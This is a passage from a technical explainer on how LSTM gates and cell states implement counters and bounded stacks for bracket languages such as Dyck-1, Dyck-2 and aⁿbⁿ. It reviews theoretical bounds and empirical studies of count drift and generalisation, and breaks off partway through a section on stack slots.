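# Reading counters and stacks in the gates and cell states of trained LSTMs

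## LSTM memory, counters and stacks

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers from each step to the next as its memory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the design in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997), and engineers later used it for handwriting recognition, translation and language modelling.

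Many sequences contain parts that open and must later close. Brackets are the simplest case, and clauses are another. The blog post *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs* gives the example "The chef who went to the stores is exceptional", where "is" agrees with "chef" even though a clause ending in a plural noun separates them. An LSTM that handles such sequences must store something about what is still open. It might store the number of open items, an ordered list of them, or something cruder, such as the last few symbols, that happens to give right answers on the sequences tested. Researchers look inside trained networks to find out which of these they store.

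### The LSTM equations

At step t the network receives a vector x_t that encodes the current symbol. It already holds two vectors from the step before: the cell state c_{t-1}, which is its internal memory, and the hidden state h_{t-1}, which is the part of that memory it exposes. From these it computes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(b_f + W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1}) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(b_i + W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1}) && \text{input gate}\\
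o_t &= \sigma(b_o + W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1}) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(b_c + W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1}) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The function σ squashes any number to between 0 and 1, tanh squashes it to between -1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the matrices W and U and the biases b, which then stay fixed while the network reads.

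Each cell has its own three gates. The forget gate sets what fraction of the old value is kept, and the input gate sets what fraction of a new candidate value is added. The output gate multiplies the tanh of the result to give the hidden value, which feeds both the network's prediction and the gates at the next step. If a cell holds 2, its forget gate is at 0.5, its input gate at 0.2 and its candidate at -1, the new cell value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × (-1) = 0.8. With the output gate fully open, the hidden value is tanh(0.8), or about 0.66.

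Gates, candidates and hidden values have fixed ranges, but the cell state does not. Its update is a sum, so if the forget gate stays at 1, the cell state can change by up to 1 at every step for as long as the input lasts. If the gates and the candidate are also saturated, meaning they are at the ends of their ranges, each step adds 1, subtracts 1 or leaves the state unchanged, so the cell can count.

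The gates depend on the old cell state only through the hidden state. A cell whose output gate is at 0 has no effect on the next step's gates, so a value can stay in the cell state for many steps without appearing in the hidden state. Even when the output gate is open, large values are hard to tell apart in the hidden state, because tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(4) is about 0.999. Someone who inspects only the hidden state can therefore miss much of what the cell state holds. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) points out that an LSTM can easily test whether a cell is at zero but cannot reliably compare two cells with each other.

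The 1997 design had no forget gate, so each cell carried its old value forward with a fixed weight of 1.0. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added the gate because the cell state could grow until the network broke down on a continuous stream of input with no marked sequence ends. Some versions have "peephole" connections directly from a cell to its gates. The equations above and those of Weiss and colleagues omit them. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared eight variants with a standard version in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate and the tanh on the output were the most critical parts.

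### Three machines and their stores

The words "counter" and "stack" come from automata theory. In this theory, an automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it, and a language is a set of strings. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, describes the more powerful automata as a finite control unit attached to a data structure, which differs from one kind of automaton to another. The control unit updates the structure at each symbol and can inspect only a finite summary of it.

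A finite automaton stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed, finite set. It can track whether the number of a's so far is even, or what the last three symbols were, but it cannot keep a count that has no upper limit.

A counter machine adds a fixed number of integer counters to a finite automaton. At each symbol it can raise a counter, lower it, reset it to zero or leave it unchanged, and it can test whether the counter is at zero. In *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, Merrill (2020) traces a one-counter machine that accepts a run of a's followed by equally many b's. On `aabb` the counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0 and the machine accepts. On `aaba` it goes 1, 2, 1, and then the control unit reads an a after a b and moves to a rejecting state.

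A pushdown automaton adds a stack instead. It can push an item onto the top, read the top item or pop it off, and it can reach lower items only by removing the ones above. The stack records what each item was as well as how many there are. If there is only one kind of item, a stack stores only its height, so *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines a one-counter machine as a pushdown automaton with a single stack symbol. But several counters can do things that one stack cannot. Two counters are enough to check that a string has equal runs of a's, b's and c's, whereas a stack has to remove its record of the a's to match them against the b's, which leaves nothing to compare with the c's.

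A machine with two counters can carry out any computation if it has unlimited time. Counter machines become weak only when they work in real time, with one update per input symbol. An LSTM also makes one update per symbol, so the real-time machine is the right comparison.

### The test languages

Researchers train and test LSTMs on artificial languages because they know in advance which store each one needs.

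| Language | A string in it | A string outside it | Store that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | `aabb` | `aab` | one counter |
| Dyck-1 | `(()())` | `())(` | one counter |
| Shuffle-2 | `([)]` | `])[(` | two counters |
| Dyck-2 | `([])` | `([)]` | a stack |
| Dyck-(2,2) | `([])` | `([()])` | a finite automaton |

The language aⁿbⁿ consists of n a's followed by n b's, so its counter rises to n and then falls back to zero. Dyck-1 contains the correctly nested strings of one bracket type. Its counter may change direction any number of times, but it must never go below zero and must end at zero. The string `())(` has as many opening as closing brackets but is not in Dyck-1, because the count drops to -1 at the third symbol. Suzgun and colleagues call counting with unlimited changes of direction "dynamic counting" and consider it a harder test of a network than aⁿbⁿ.

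Shuffle-2 interleaves two Dyck-1 strings that use different brackets. Each type must balance on its own, but the two may cross, as in `([)]`. The general form, Shuffle-k, has k bracket types, and *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) assigns it one counter per type. Dyck-2 also has two bracket types but forbids crossing, so every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open.

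Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, introduced the bounded version, Dyck-(k,m), which contains the correctly nested strings of k bracket types whose depth (opening brackets so far minus closing ones) never exceeds m. They chose it because human sentences rarely nest clauses more than three deep. With this bound, a finite automaton is enough, because it can give each possible stack content its own state. For two bracket types and at most two open brackets, there are only seven possible contents: one when the stack is empty, two with a single item and four with a pair.

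### Why counts cannot replace a stack

The Dyck-2 prefixes `([` and `[(` both have depth 2, with one open round bracket and one open square bracket. They differ in their stack contents, meaning the types of the open brackets and their order, so the next closing bracket must be `]` after `([` and `)` after `[(`. A network that stores only the depth, or only the number of open brackets of each type, holds the same values after both prefixes. It therefore makes the same prediction for both, which is wrong for one of them.

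The same pair of prefixes causes no difficulty in Shuffle-2, since either closing bracket may follow either prefix. Suzgun and colleagues trained their networks to predict, after every symbol, the set of symbols that could legally follow. After `([`, the only closing bracket in that set is `]` in Dyck-2, but both closing brackets are in it in Shuffle-2. A network can therefore need a different store for each task even when the input is identical.

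A counter machine can distinguish `([` from `[(` by recording the last symbol in its finite control unit, but this fails for longer prefixes. A run of n opening brackets of two types can take 2ⁿ forms, and each form needs its own sequence of closing brackets. A counter that moves by at most 1 per symbol has at most 2n + 1 possible values after n symbols. For n = 20, two counters have at most 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations of values, or 168,100 if the control unit has 100 states. There are 1,048,576 prefixes of that length, so some must leave the machine with the same combination of counter values and control state, and it cannot treat them differently from then on. Adding counters or states only increases the length at which this happens, because the number of combinations grows as a power of n while the number of prefixes grows exponentially.

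Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) describe the same contrast in terms of memory in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*. Counting over an input of length n takes a number of bits proportional to log n, while telling every input sequence apart takes a number proportional to n. They place the saturated LSTM, an idealised network in which step functions replace σ and tanh, in the log n class with counter machines.

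A counter can also produce the same behavior as a stack. Merrill gives the example of logical expressions with the operator written first, such as "or 0 1". A single counter can check whether an expression is well formed by adding 1 for each two-place operator and subtracting 1 for each value. The expression is well formed if the count first reaches -1 at the last symbol. But no real-time counter machine can evaluate such expressions, because the result depends on which operator applies to which values. A network could therefore distinguish well-formed expressions from malformed ones perfectly without recording their structure.

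### What a network of fixed size can hold

A real LSTM has a fixed number of cells and stores each value in a fixed number of bits. Hewitt and colleagues observe that a memory of d numbers with p bits each has at most 2^{dp} configurations. Strictly speaking, every trained LSTM is therefore a finite automaton, so it cannot count without limit or hold a stack of unlimited depth.

In practice, limited precision restricts stacks far more than counters. Counting to a million takes 20 bits, whereas recording the order of a million open brackets of two types takes a million bits. A standard 32-bit floating-point number can count up in ones without error to more than 16 million. Weiss and colleagues estimated that a known scheme for packing a stack of binary digits into one such number runs out of precision after roughly 15 pushes. An LSTM can therefore loosely be called a counter machine, but any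 stack in it has bounded depth. With k bracket types, a network must distinguish all k^m possible stacks of depth m, so if it stores d numbers of p bits each, it can handle a depth of at most dp / log₂ k. For ten 32-bit numbers and two bracket types, that maximum is 320. The bound holds for any method of storage, but it does not predict what a network will learn in training.

A finite automaton can recognise a bracket language if its nesting depth is bounded, so asking whether an LSTM has learned a stack for such a language means asking how its memory is organised and how far it generalises. Two types of bracket nested up to ten deep give 2,047 possible stack contents. One network might represent each with a separate, unrelated pattern of activity, while another might divide its memory into ten slots, with one bracket in each, and apply the same push and pop at every level. Both could score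 perfectly on every string within the bound, but the network with slots has far less to learn and would probably cope better with combinations of brackets that were missing from its training data. Hewitt and colleagues proved that suitable gate settings give an LSTM such slots, but their proof doesn't establish whether training produces them.

Researchers use four kinds of evidence to look for counters and stacks in trained LSTMs. Activation traces plot the gates and cells at each step as the network reads a string, which makes it easy to spot a cell that rises and falls with the nesting depth. Probes are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict a property, such as the depth or the type of the top bracket, from the network's activations. In interventions, researchers change the activations, for instance by removing a unit, and measure the effect on the network's predictions. Researchers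 also compare the network with an automaton, often one extracted from the network itself, and look for strings on which the two disagree.

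## How an LSTM counts, and how its counts drift

A saturated LSTM cell can count, and Weiss and colleagues gave the settings for each operation, where c is the cell's old value:

| Operation | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New cell value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count up | 1 | 1 | +1 | c + 1 |
| count down | 1 | 1 | -1 | c - 1 |
| hold | 1 | 0 | any | c |
| reset | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

The Dyck-1 string `(()())` takes one cell through the following values, with the forget, input and output gates at 1 throughout:

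| Symbol | Candidate | Cell state | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | +1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| `)` | -1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| `(` | +1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| `)` | -1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| `)` | -1 | 0 | 0 |

After each symbol, the cell holds the current depth. The hidden state is the tanh of the depth, so it is 0 when no bracket is open and at least 0.76 otherwise. An output layer can decide whether a closing bracket may come next by comparing the hidden state with a threshold such as 0.4.

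Holding a count is useful when a network has several counters. In Shuffle-2, one cell can count round brackets and hold its value while the network reads square ones, and another cell can do the reverse. A reset clears the count in one step, whatever its size.

A single cell that only adds and subtracts accepts some unbalanced strings. On `())(` its count goes 1, 0, -1, 0, ending at zero just as it would on a balanced string. To reject these strings, the network can use another cell as a flag that switches on when a closing bracket arrives while the count is zero, and then stays on. The flag cell's gates receive the previous hidden state, which encodes whether the counter was at zero.

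*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) turned this recipe into weights for aⁿbⁿ. The hand-built network has three cells. Two store a constant 1, and the third stores the number of a's minus the number of b's. The input and forget gates have biases of 127, which keep them at 1 for every symbol. The counting cell's candidate receives +127 for an a and -127 for a b, which tanh turns into +1 and -1. Its output gate opens only on a b. The network made no errors for n from 1 to 1,500, and the construction is correct for any n.

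Plots of this network's input and forget gates would be flat lines at 1, even though it counts perfectly. Its hidden state would not reflect the count while the network reads the a's. The counting is visible only in the candidate and the cell state.

Inputs of 127 are larger than necessary. σ(5) is about 0.993 and σ(10) about 0.99995. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, and tanh does so above about 9. An LSTM with weights of ordinary size could therefore count without error, up to the limit the number format sets.

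### Why a GRU cannot count this way

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler gated network, and people often treat it as a near-equivalent of the LSTM. It has no separate cell state, and a single gate z does the work of both the forget gate and the input gate:

$$
h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t
$$

In a GRU, the candidate is again the output of a tanh. The two weights, z and 1 - z, add up to 1, so the new state is an average of the old state and the candidate. Both are between -1 and 1, so the new state is too. An LSTM can keep all of the old value and add all of the new one, because its forget and input gates can both be at 1, but a GRU that keeps all of the old value adds nothing.

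A GRU can still count over a limited range by using small steps, but the steps are hard to keep equal. Suppose a unit starts at 0.5 and the gate z stays at 0.9. A candidate of +1 moves the unit to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55, and another moves it to 0.595, a slightly smaller step. A candidate of -1 then takes it down to about 0.436, a drop more than three times as large as either rise. Equal steps would require the gate and the candidate to take precise intermediate values that change with the count. Weiss and colleagues conclude that a GRU can learn to count up to some bound present in training but will generalise poorly beyond it. They add that an LSTM also loses its single-cell counter if its designer sets the input gate to 1 minus the forget gate.

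A network could also spread a count over several units, like the digits of a binary number. Weiss and colleagues proved that the simple recurrent network, an older design without gates, cannot implement a binary counter of three or more digits that counts both up and down. They also argue that training on short strings provides no signal for learning to carry into digits that the counts in those strings never reach.

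Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, generalized the contrast between GRUs and LSTMs. He multiplied all of a network's weights by a number N and let N grow without limit, which pushes every gate to 0 or 1. In that limit, a GRU unit can hold only -1, 0 or 1, however long the string is, so the GRU is a finite automaton. The number of values an LSTM cell can hold grows in proportion to the string length n, as it does for any counter, so the number of combinations for k cells grows at most as n^k.

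This gives an upper bound on the LSTM's power. Every language it accepts in this limit is a real-time log-space language, which a machine can recognise with one step per symbol and a memory of order log n bits for an input of length n. The bound rules out, for example, the language of strings followed by a marker and then their own reversal, which a machine with a stack can recognise easily. The construction of Weiss and colleagues gives a lower bound by showing that the LSTM can do at least as much as a simplified counter machine, in which the current symbol alone determines how the counters change.

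Merrill's theory assumes infinite weights, which trained networks do not have, and he found that trained GRUs did better than it predicts. He trained networks with two units to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's, n b's and a final c, with n from 5 to 1,000, and tested them with n from 2,000 to 2,200. The simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM all predicted at least 99.9% of symbols correctly. He suggests that Weiss and colleagues had less success with GRUs because they trained the networks to accept or reject whole strings, which is harder to learn from than next-symbol prediction.

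He then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the networks' states. The LSTM stayed at 99.9%, while the GRU fell to 53.9% and the simple network to 49.9%. All three still predicted every c. A network that predicted c after every b would also do so and score about 50%, because it would be right about the a's and the c but wrong about almost all the b's, which make up half the string. The noise was much larger relative to the GRU's counts than to the LSTM's. A GRU unit has a range of 2, so a thousand evenly spaced counts would lie 0.002 apart, and noise of 0.1 would span fifty of them. For an LSTM cell that counts in steps of 1, the same noise is a tenth of a count. The experiment shows that a GRU can count a long way, but only by relying on very small differences in its state.

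### Counters in trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units to accept or reject strings. The training strings had n up to 100 for aⁿbⁿ and up to 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ.

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | correct up to n = 256, then accepts one b too many | accepts one b too many above n = 38, rejects correct strings above n = 198 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | correct up to n = 100, rejects correct strings above n = 120 | accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, rejects correct strings above n = 63 |
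| Near-miss test, aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 87.0% |
| Near-miss test, aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The GRU made mistakes within its training range on both aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, while the LSTM counted correctly to at least twice the longest n it had trained on. Plots of the LSTM's cell states showed one clear counting cell for aⁿbⁿ and two for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The GRU's state had no such clear structure.

For the near-miss test, Weiss and colleagues drew 1,000 strings for each language and shifted the length of each run by a random amount between -2 and 2, so most of the strings are outside the language. If every shift is equally likely, a network that rejects everything would score 80% on aⁿbⁿ and 96% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The GRU therefore did worse than its scores suggest, since its 87.0% on aⁿbⁿ is only a little above that baseline and its 86.9% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ is well below it.

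In both of these languages the counter changes direction only once. Suzgun and colleagues tested counters that have to change direction many times, using Dyck-1, Shuffle-2 and Shuffle-6. They trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols and tested on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the network predicted the right set of possible next symbols at every position. The networks were small, with three units for Dyck-1, four for Shuffle-2 and eight for Shuffle-6, so that they could not easily memorise the training set. Each experiment had ten runs. On the longer strings the median accuracies were as follows, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets:

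| Language | Simple recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19% (0.06–24.44) | 84.38% (67.68–95.58) | 100% (99.98–100) |
| Shuffle-2 | 2.75% (0.54–25.58) | 93.12% (83.70–95.18) | 99.35% (96.84–99.98) |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15% (0–0.64) | 85.14% (51.96–97.30) | 98.14% (82.92–99.72) |

On strings of the training length, the GRU's median was above 99.7% for all three languages, close to the LSTM's 100%. The two designs differed clearly only on the longer strings.

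In one of the eight-unit networks trained on Shuffle-6, six cells each tracked the depth of a different bracket type, rising and falling in even steps. This is stronger evidence of counting than one matching cell would be, because the task needs exactly six counters and the six depths vary independently. LSTMs also learned Dyck-1 with one unit and Shuffle-2 with two, so they needed only one unit per counter on those tasks.

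However, the Dyck-1 strings in these tests were all correctly nested, so the networks never received a closing bracket that had nothing to close. For the Shuffle-2 task, Suzgun and colleagues generated strings with a Dyck-2 grammar and changed only the target predictions, so the brackets never crossed. The tests therefore show that the one-unit network can track the depth of correctly nested strings, but not that it can reject a string like `())(`.

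### How counts drift

Weiss and colleagues' LSTM began to accept one b too many above n = 256 because its gates and candidates were close to the ends of their ranges but didn't reach them, so small errors added up. Such errors can come from unequal steps or from a forget gate below 1, and the two kinds of error behave very differently.

Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. If the forget gate is exactly 1, n rises and n falls leave the cell at

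$$
0.99n - 0.98n = 0.01n
$$

At n = 50 the leftover is 0.5, halfway between a count of 0 and a count of 1. At n = 100 it is 1, and the network behaves as if one a were still unmatched. Their trained network counted correctly up to n = 256, so if unequal steps were its only source of error, the steps must have differed by about 0.002.

The other fault is a leak. Suppose the steps are exactly +1 and -1 but the forget gate is 0.99, so that the cell loses 1% of its value at every step. After n opening brackets the cell holds

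$$
1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{n-1} = \frac{1 - 0.99^n}{1 - 0.99}
$$

If the forget gate is 0.99 instead of 1 and each opening bracket adds 1, the cell holds about 63 after 100 opening brackets. It can never exceed 100, because at 100 the leak removes as much at each step as an opening bracket adds. Closing brackets then lower the count too quickly, because each one subtracts 1 while the leak also shrinks the count towards zero. After m closing brackets the cell holds 163.4 × 0.99^m - 100, which reaches zero at m of about 49, when 51 brackets are still open. After the remaining closing brackets, the cell holds about -40.

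The error from unequal steps depends only on how many brackets the string contains. The error from a leak also depends on how deep they are:

| String | Final value with steps +0.99 and -0.98, forget gate 1 | Final value with steps +1 and -1, forget gate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs side by side, `()()()…` | 0.5 | -0.3 |
| 50 pairs nested, `(((…)))` | 0.5 | -15.6 |
| 100 pairs side by side | 1.0 | -0.4 |
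| 100 pairs nested | 1.0 | -40.2 |

Researchers can therefore find out which fault a trained network has by giving it the same number of brackets in both arrangements and comparing the final cell values. A network with a leak can look very accurate on shallow strings of any length but fail on a deep string of a few dozen symbols.

Leaks are also harder to avoid. For n nested pairs, the error is roughly n² times the forget gate's distance from 1, as long as that product is small compared with n. Keeping the error within half a count at n = 256 requires a forget gate within about 0.000008 of 1, which takes an input to σ of nearly 12. The slope of σ there is also about 0.000008, so gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the gate very slowly.

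Most of this drift is invisible in the hidden state, where counts of 3 and 4 differ by only about 0.004, compared with 0.76 between counts of 0 and 1. From about 9 upwards, tanh rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a leaking cell that holds 63 instead of 100 produces exactly the same hidden state as a perfect one. The network's predictions stay correct too, since a closing bracket is legal at either count. The error affects predictions only when the cell comes back near zero, so a network can hold a badly wrong count for a long time without making a mistake.

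### Exact conditions and long strings

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, worked out when the simplest recurrent network counts brackets exactly. The network has one linear cell, which at each step multiplies its old value by a weight *U* and adds *a* for an opening bracket or *b* for a closing one. To count exactly, it must end at zero if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and only then. They proved that this happens if and only if *U* = 1 and *a*/*b* = -1.

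The proof uses a few short strings. The string `()` ends at Ua + b, which must be zero, so b = -Ua. The strings `(())` and `()()` must also end at zero, and setting their final values equal gives b - a = U(b - a), so either U = 1 or a = b. If a = b, then `()` requires U = -1, but `((` would then also end at zero, though it is unbalanced. Therefore U = 1 and b = -a.

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, extended the result to a cell with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Such a cell also needs a > 0. It cannot go below zero, so it ignores closing brackets that have nothing to close. They also derived the cell's value after n openings and n closings. Before the ReLU replaces negative values, it is (aUⁿ + b)(1 + U + … + Uⁿ⁻¹), which for positive U is exactly zero only if b = -aUⁿ. A network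 therefore cannot repair a leak by adjusting its steps, because any single downward step is exact for only one depth. With U = 0.99 and upward steps of 1, the exact downward step is 0.99 for one pair, 0.90 for ten nested pairs and 0.61 for fifty. A ReLU cell also ends at zero if the downward step is larger than this, but on deep enough strings it then reaches zero while brackets are still open.

In an LSTM cell, the forget gate corresponds to U, and the input gate times the candidate corresponds to a or b. If those values are the same at every occurrence of a symbol, the same conditions apply to the LSTM cell. But its gates also depend on the hidden state, so they can change with the count, and nobody has proved matching necessary conditions for the LSTM in general. The conditions are still a useful check on a trace, because one can read all three quantities directly from the activations.

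Trained networks come close to these conditions but do not meet them. El-Naggar and colleagues trained the linear cell on strings of 2, 4 and 8 brackets to classify whether a string had more opening than closing brackets. Its weights were closer to the exact values when the training strings were longer. In the version without a bias, average accuracy on strings of 50 brackets rose from 69.0% after training on 2 brackets to 89.3% after training on 4 and 92.7% after training on 8.

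The main evidence for LSTMs comes from El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*. They repeated the Dyck-1 experiment of Suzgun and colleagues with single-cell networks, then tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols, twenty times the length of the longest training string. Ten LSTMs averaged 100%, to the nearest percent, on strings of 52 to 100 symbols, but none got any of the 1,000-symbol strings right. Their first error came at symbol 917 on average, compared with 473 for the GRU. Results varied much more among networks with a ReLU cell. One of these got 4% of the long strings right, and no other network of any type got any right. A ReLU cell can count exactly without saturating anything, so training occasionally finds a good setting.

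El-Naggar and colleagues then tested strings with a fixed number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing brackets. On strings that rise to a depth of 500 and return to zero at symbol 1,000, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end. Their counters reached zero too early, so they fell faster than they had risen. The LSTMs also did better when the same 2,000 symbols formed many shallow peaks instead of a few deep ones. A slight leak would produce both results, and El-Naggar and colleagues found saturated activations in only a few networks. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, which would be expected if their downward steps are large at high counts.

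The direction of drift varies between networks. The LSTM of Weiss and colleagues had a positive remainder and accepted an extra b. But the best network that Lan and colleagues trained on aⁿbⁿ began to accept strings with one b too few at n = 73, and its counting cell dipped slightly below zero near the end.

### Why training stops short of exact counting

Longer training did not eliminate this drift in experiments by El-Naggar and colleagues. LSTMs with a lower loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce, made their first mistake later, and validation loss explained about half of the variation among 60 networks taken from different stages of training. But the loss fell more and more slowly as training went on, and none of the LSTMs handled a string of 1,000 symbols.

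Lan and colleagues argue that the loss is at fault. They trained three-cell LSTMs with 3,360 combinations of training settings and compared the best one with their hand-built counter. The longest training string had n = 21. The best trained network was correct up to n = 72 and got 77.3% of the predictable choices right on strings up to n = 1,500, where the hand-built network scored 100%. Yet their training losses were almost identical, at 0.358 each. A network trained without early stopping reached a loss of 0.357, slightly better than the perfect counter's, but scored only 65.0% on the test.

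How Lan and colleagues generated their strings helps explain this. Their generator adds each further pair with probability 0.7, so the chance that n is at least 73 is 0.7⁷³, about five in a trillion. Counting correctly on such long strings improves a network's training score by practically nothing, but matching the accidental frequencies of short strings in the training set can improve it a little.

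Common methods for discouraging overfitting make matters worse for an exact counter because they penalize large weights, and the hand-built network has many weights of 127. With one such penalty, the hand-built network scored about 250 and the trained network 17, where lower is better. Lan and colleagues replaced the penalty with the number of bits needed to write the weights down as fractions. Under this measure, called minimum description length, 127 takes fewer bits than an arbitrary value with many digits. The hand-built network then scored 3,920 and the trained one 5,880, and the perfect counter was the best point in the region they examined.

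They searched only a small region around each network, so better or worse solutions may lie elsewhere. Description length also has no usable gradient, so ordinary gradient-based training cannot minimize it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) tested the idea further by starting the search from perfect networks for several tasks. Searches that minimized description length stayed closest to the optimum and tended to preserve or simplify the networks. El-Naggar and colleagues similarly found that, in ReLU cells, weights that count exactly do not lie at a minimum of the loss in the most common training set-ups, so training can move away from a perfect counter.

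### Counting in the xLSTM

*xLSTM* (2024) extended the LSTM with exponential input gates and two kinds of layer. The sLSTM layer feeds its hidden state back into its gates, as the original LSTM does. The mLSTM layer stores a matrix instead of a list of cells, and its gates depend only on the current input.

Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, trained these networks on counting tasks at length 128 and tested them at lengths up to 2,048. At 2,048, sixteen times the training length, a network made only of mLSTM layers scored 0.892 on aⁿbⁿ and 0.932 on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, so it generalised well but did not count exactly. A network that mixed both layer types was perfect on tasks that a finite automaton can do, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, but did worse than the pure mLSTM on the hardest long counting tasks. The team includes xLSTM developers, among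 them Hochreiter.

Hartl and colleagues also tested Mamba-2, a competing design whose input and forget gates share parameters. Its score on aⁿbⁿ fell from 1.000 at the training length to 0.241 at length 2,048. They had expected this because they regard Mamba-2's shared gates as similar to the GRU's. The comparison is not exact, because their equations give Mamba-2 a learned exponent, and setting it to zero would hold the forget gate at 1 while the input gate stayed open. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that models in Mamba-2's family can recognise aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-1 with unbounded counters. Mamba-2's failure therefore seems to come more from training than from a limit on what the design can express.

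The sLSTM also makes counts harder to read from its hidden state, because it divides the cell value by a running total of the input gates. If the gates stay at 1, that total is the number of steps so far, and the hidden state, before any output gate is applied, is the count divided by the length of the string so far. One open bracket after 2,000 symbols would appear as 0.0005.

### Reading a counter-shaped trace

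When a cell rises by an even step at each opening bracket and falls by an even step at each closing one, the network has stored the depth, at least over the range plotted. The evidence is strongest when particular cells match particular depths, as with the six cells and six depths in Shuffle-6, or when the network has only one cell, so no other cell could hold the count. In larger networks, other cells may correct the visible counter or replace it. Lan and colleagues could not tell what the other two cells in their best trained network contributed.

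A plot over 50 or 100 symbols cannot show that the count is exact, because an error of 0.002 per pair is too small to see and a forget gate of 0.9999 looks the same as one of 1. It is better to measure the forget gate and the two step sizes, then calculate the length at which the count should fail. If the network fails at about that length, the counter probably explains its behaviour. If it stays correct well past that length, it must be using something else as well.

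High accuracy does not settle the matter either, because much depends on the wrong strings in the test. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that its LSTM baseline achieved perfect accuracy on all its tasks, counting included. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, show how quickly such a picture can change. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with ten random starting points. They built three datasets in which the wrong strings were random, or a limited number of edits away from correct ones, or near misses such as a string with one a too few and one b too many. They also trained a second set of networks in which the LSTM kept its random initial weights and only the final classifier learned. The mean accuracies on aⁿbⁿcⁿ were:

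| Wrong strings | Fully trained LSTM | Random LSTM with trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| random | 99.28% | 93.14% |
| limited edits | 90.17% | 78.60% |
| near misses | 74.35% | 74.48% |

An LSTM that had learned nothing scored 93% when the wrong strings were random, so a score in the nineties is weak evidence of a counter. When the wrong strings were near misses, training did not improve the average score, although the best trained network scored 87.49% and the best random one 75.64%. Dave and colleagues also plotted the cells of LSTMs trained on Dyck-1 and found that the count built up over consecutive opening brackets, then collapsed at a closing bracket.

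This result is much worse than those of Weiss and Suzgun, probably in part because the training differed. The networks of Suzgun and colleagues were given the correct answer after every symbol, whereas those of Dave and colleagues were trained on one answer per string, read from the final hidden state. Weiss and colleagues also trained on whole strings, but with n up to 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and tested at no more than about three times that. A limit of 40 symbols allows n of only 13, and 500 symbols allows 166, more than twelve times as much. Whether an LSTM learns to count depends heavily on how it is trained, and a trace from one network is weak evidence about another with the same design.

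The lack of a count-like trace is also weak evidence that a network isn't counting. Merrill's two-unit GRUs had no readily interpretable counter, yet they kept track of more than 2,000 a's. And a count-like trace can appear in a network that has failed at its task, as it did in the LSTMs that Suzgun and colleagues trained on Dyck-2.

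## How an LSTM can hold a stack

A counting cell stores how many brackets are open, but Dyck-2 also requires their types and order. Hewitt and colleagues therefore divide the cell state into slots, one for each level of nesting, and give weights that make the gates push and pop brackets in those slots. Their construction handles k types of bracket nested at most m deep.

### Slots in the cell state

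Each slot has k cells, one for each bracket type. A slot that holds a bracket has a 1 in the cell for that bracket's type and 0 in the others (a one-hot code). An empty slot has only zeros. Slot 1 holds the oldest open bracket and later ones fill slots 2, 3 and so on, so the top of the stack is the last occupied slot. A bracket stays in its slot until the matching bracket closes it.

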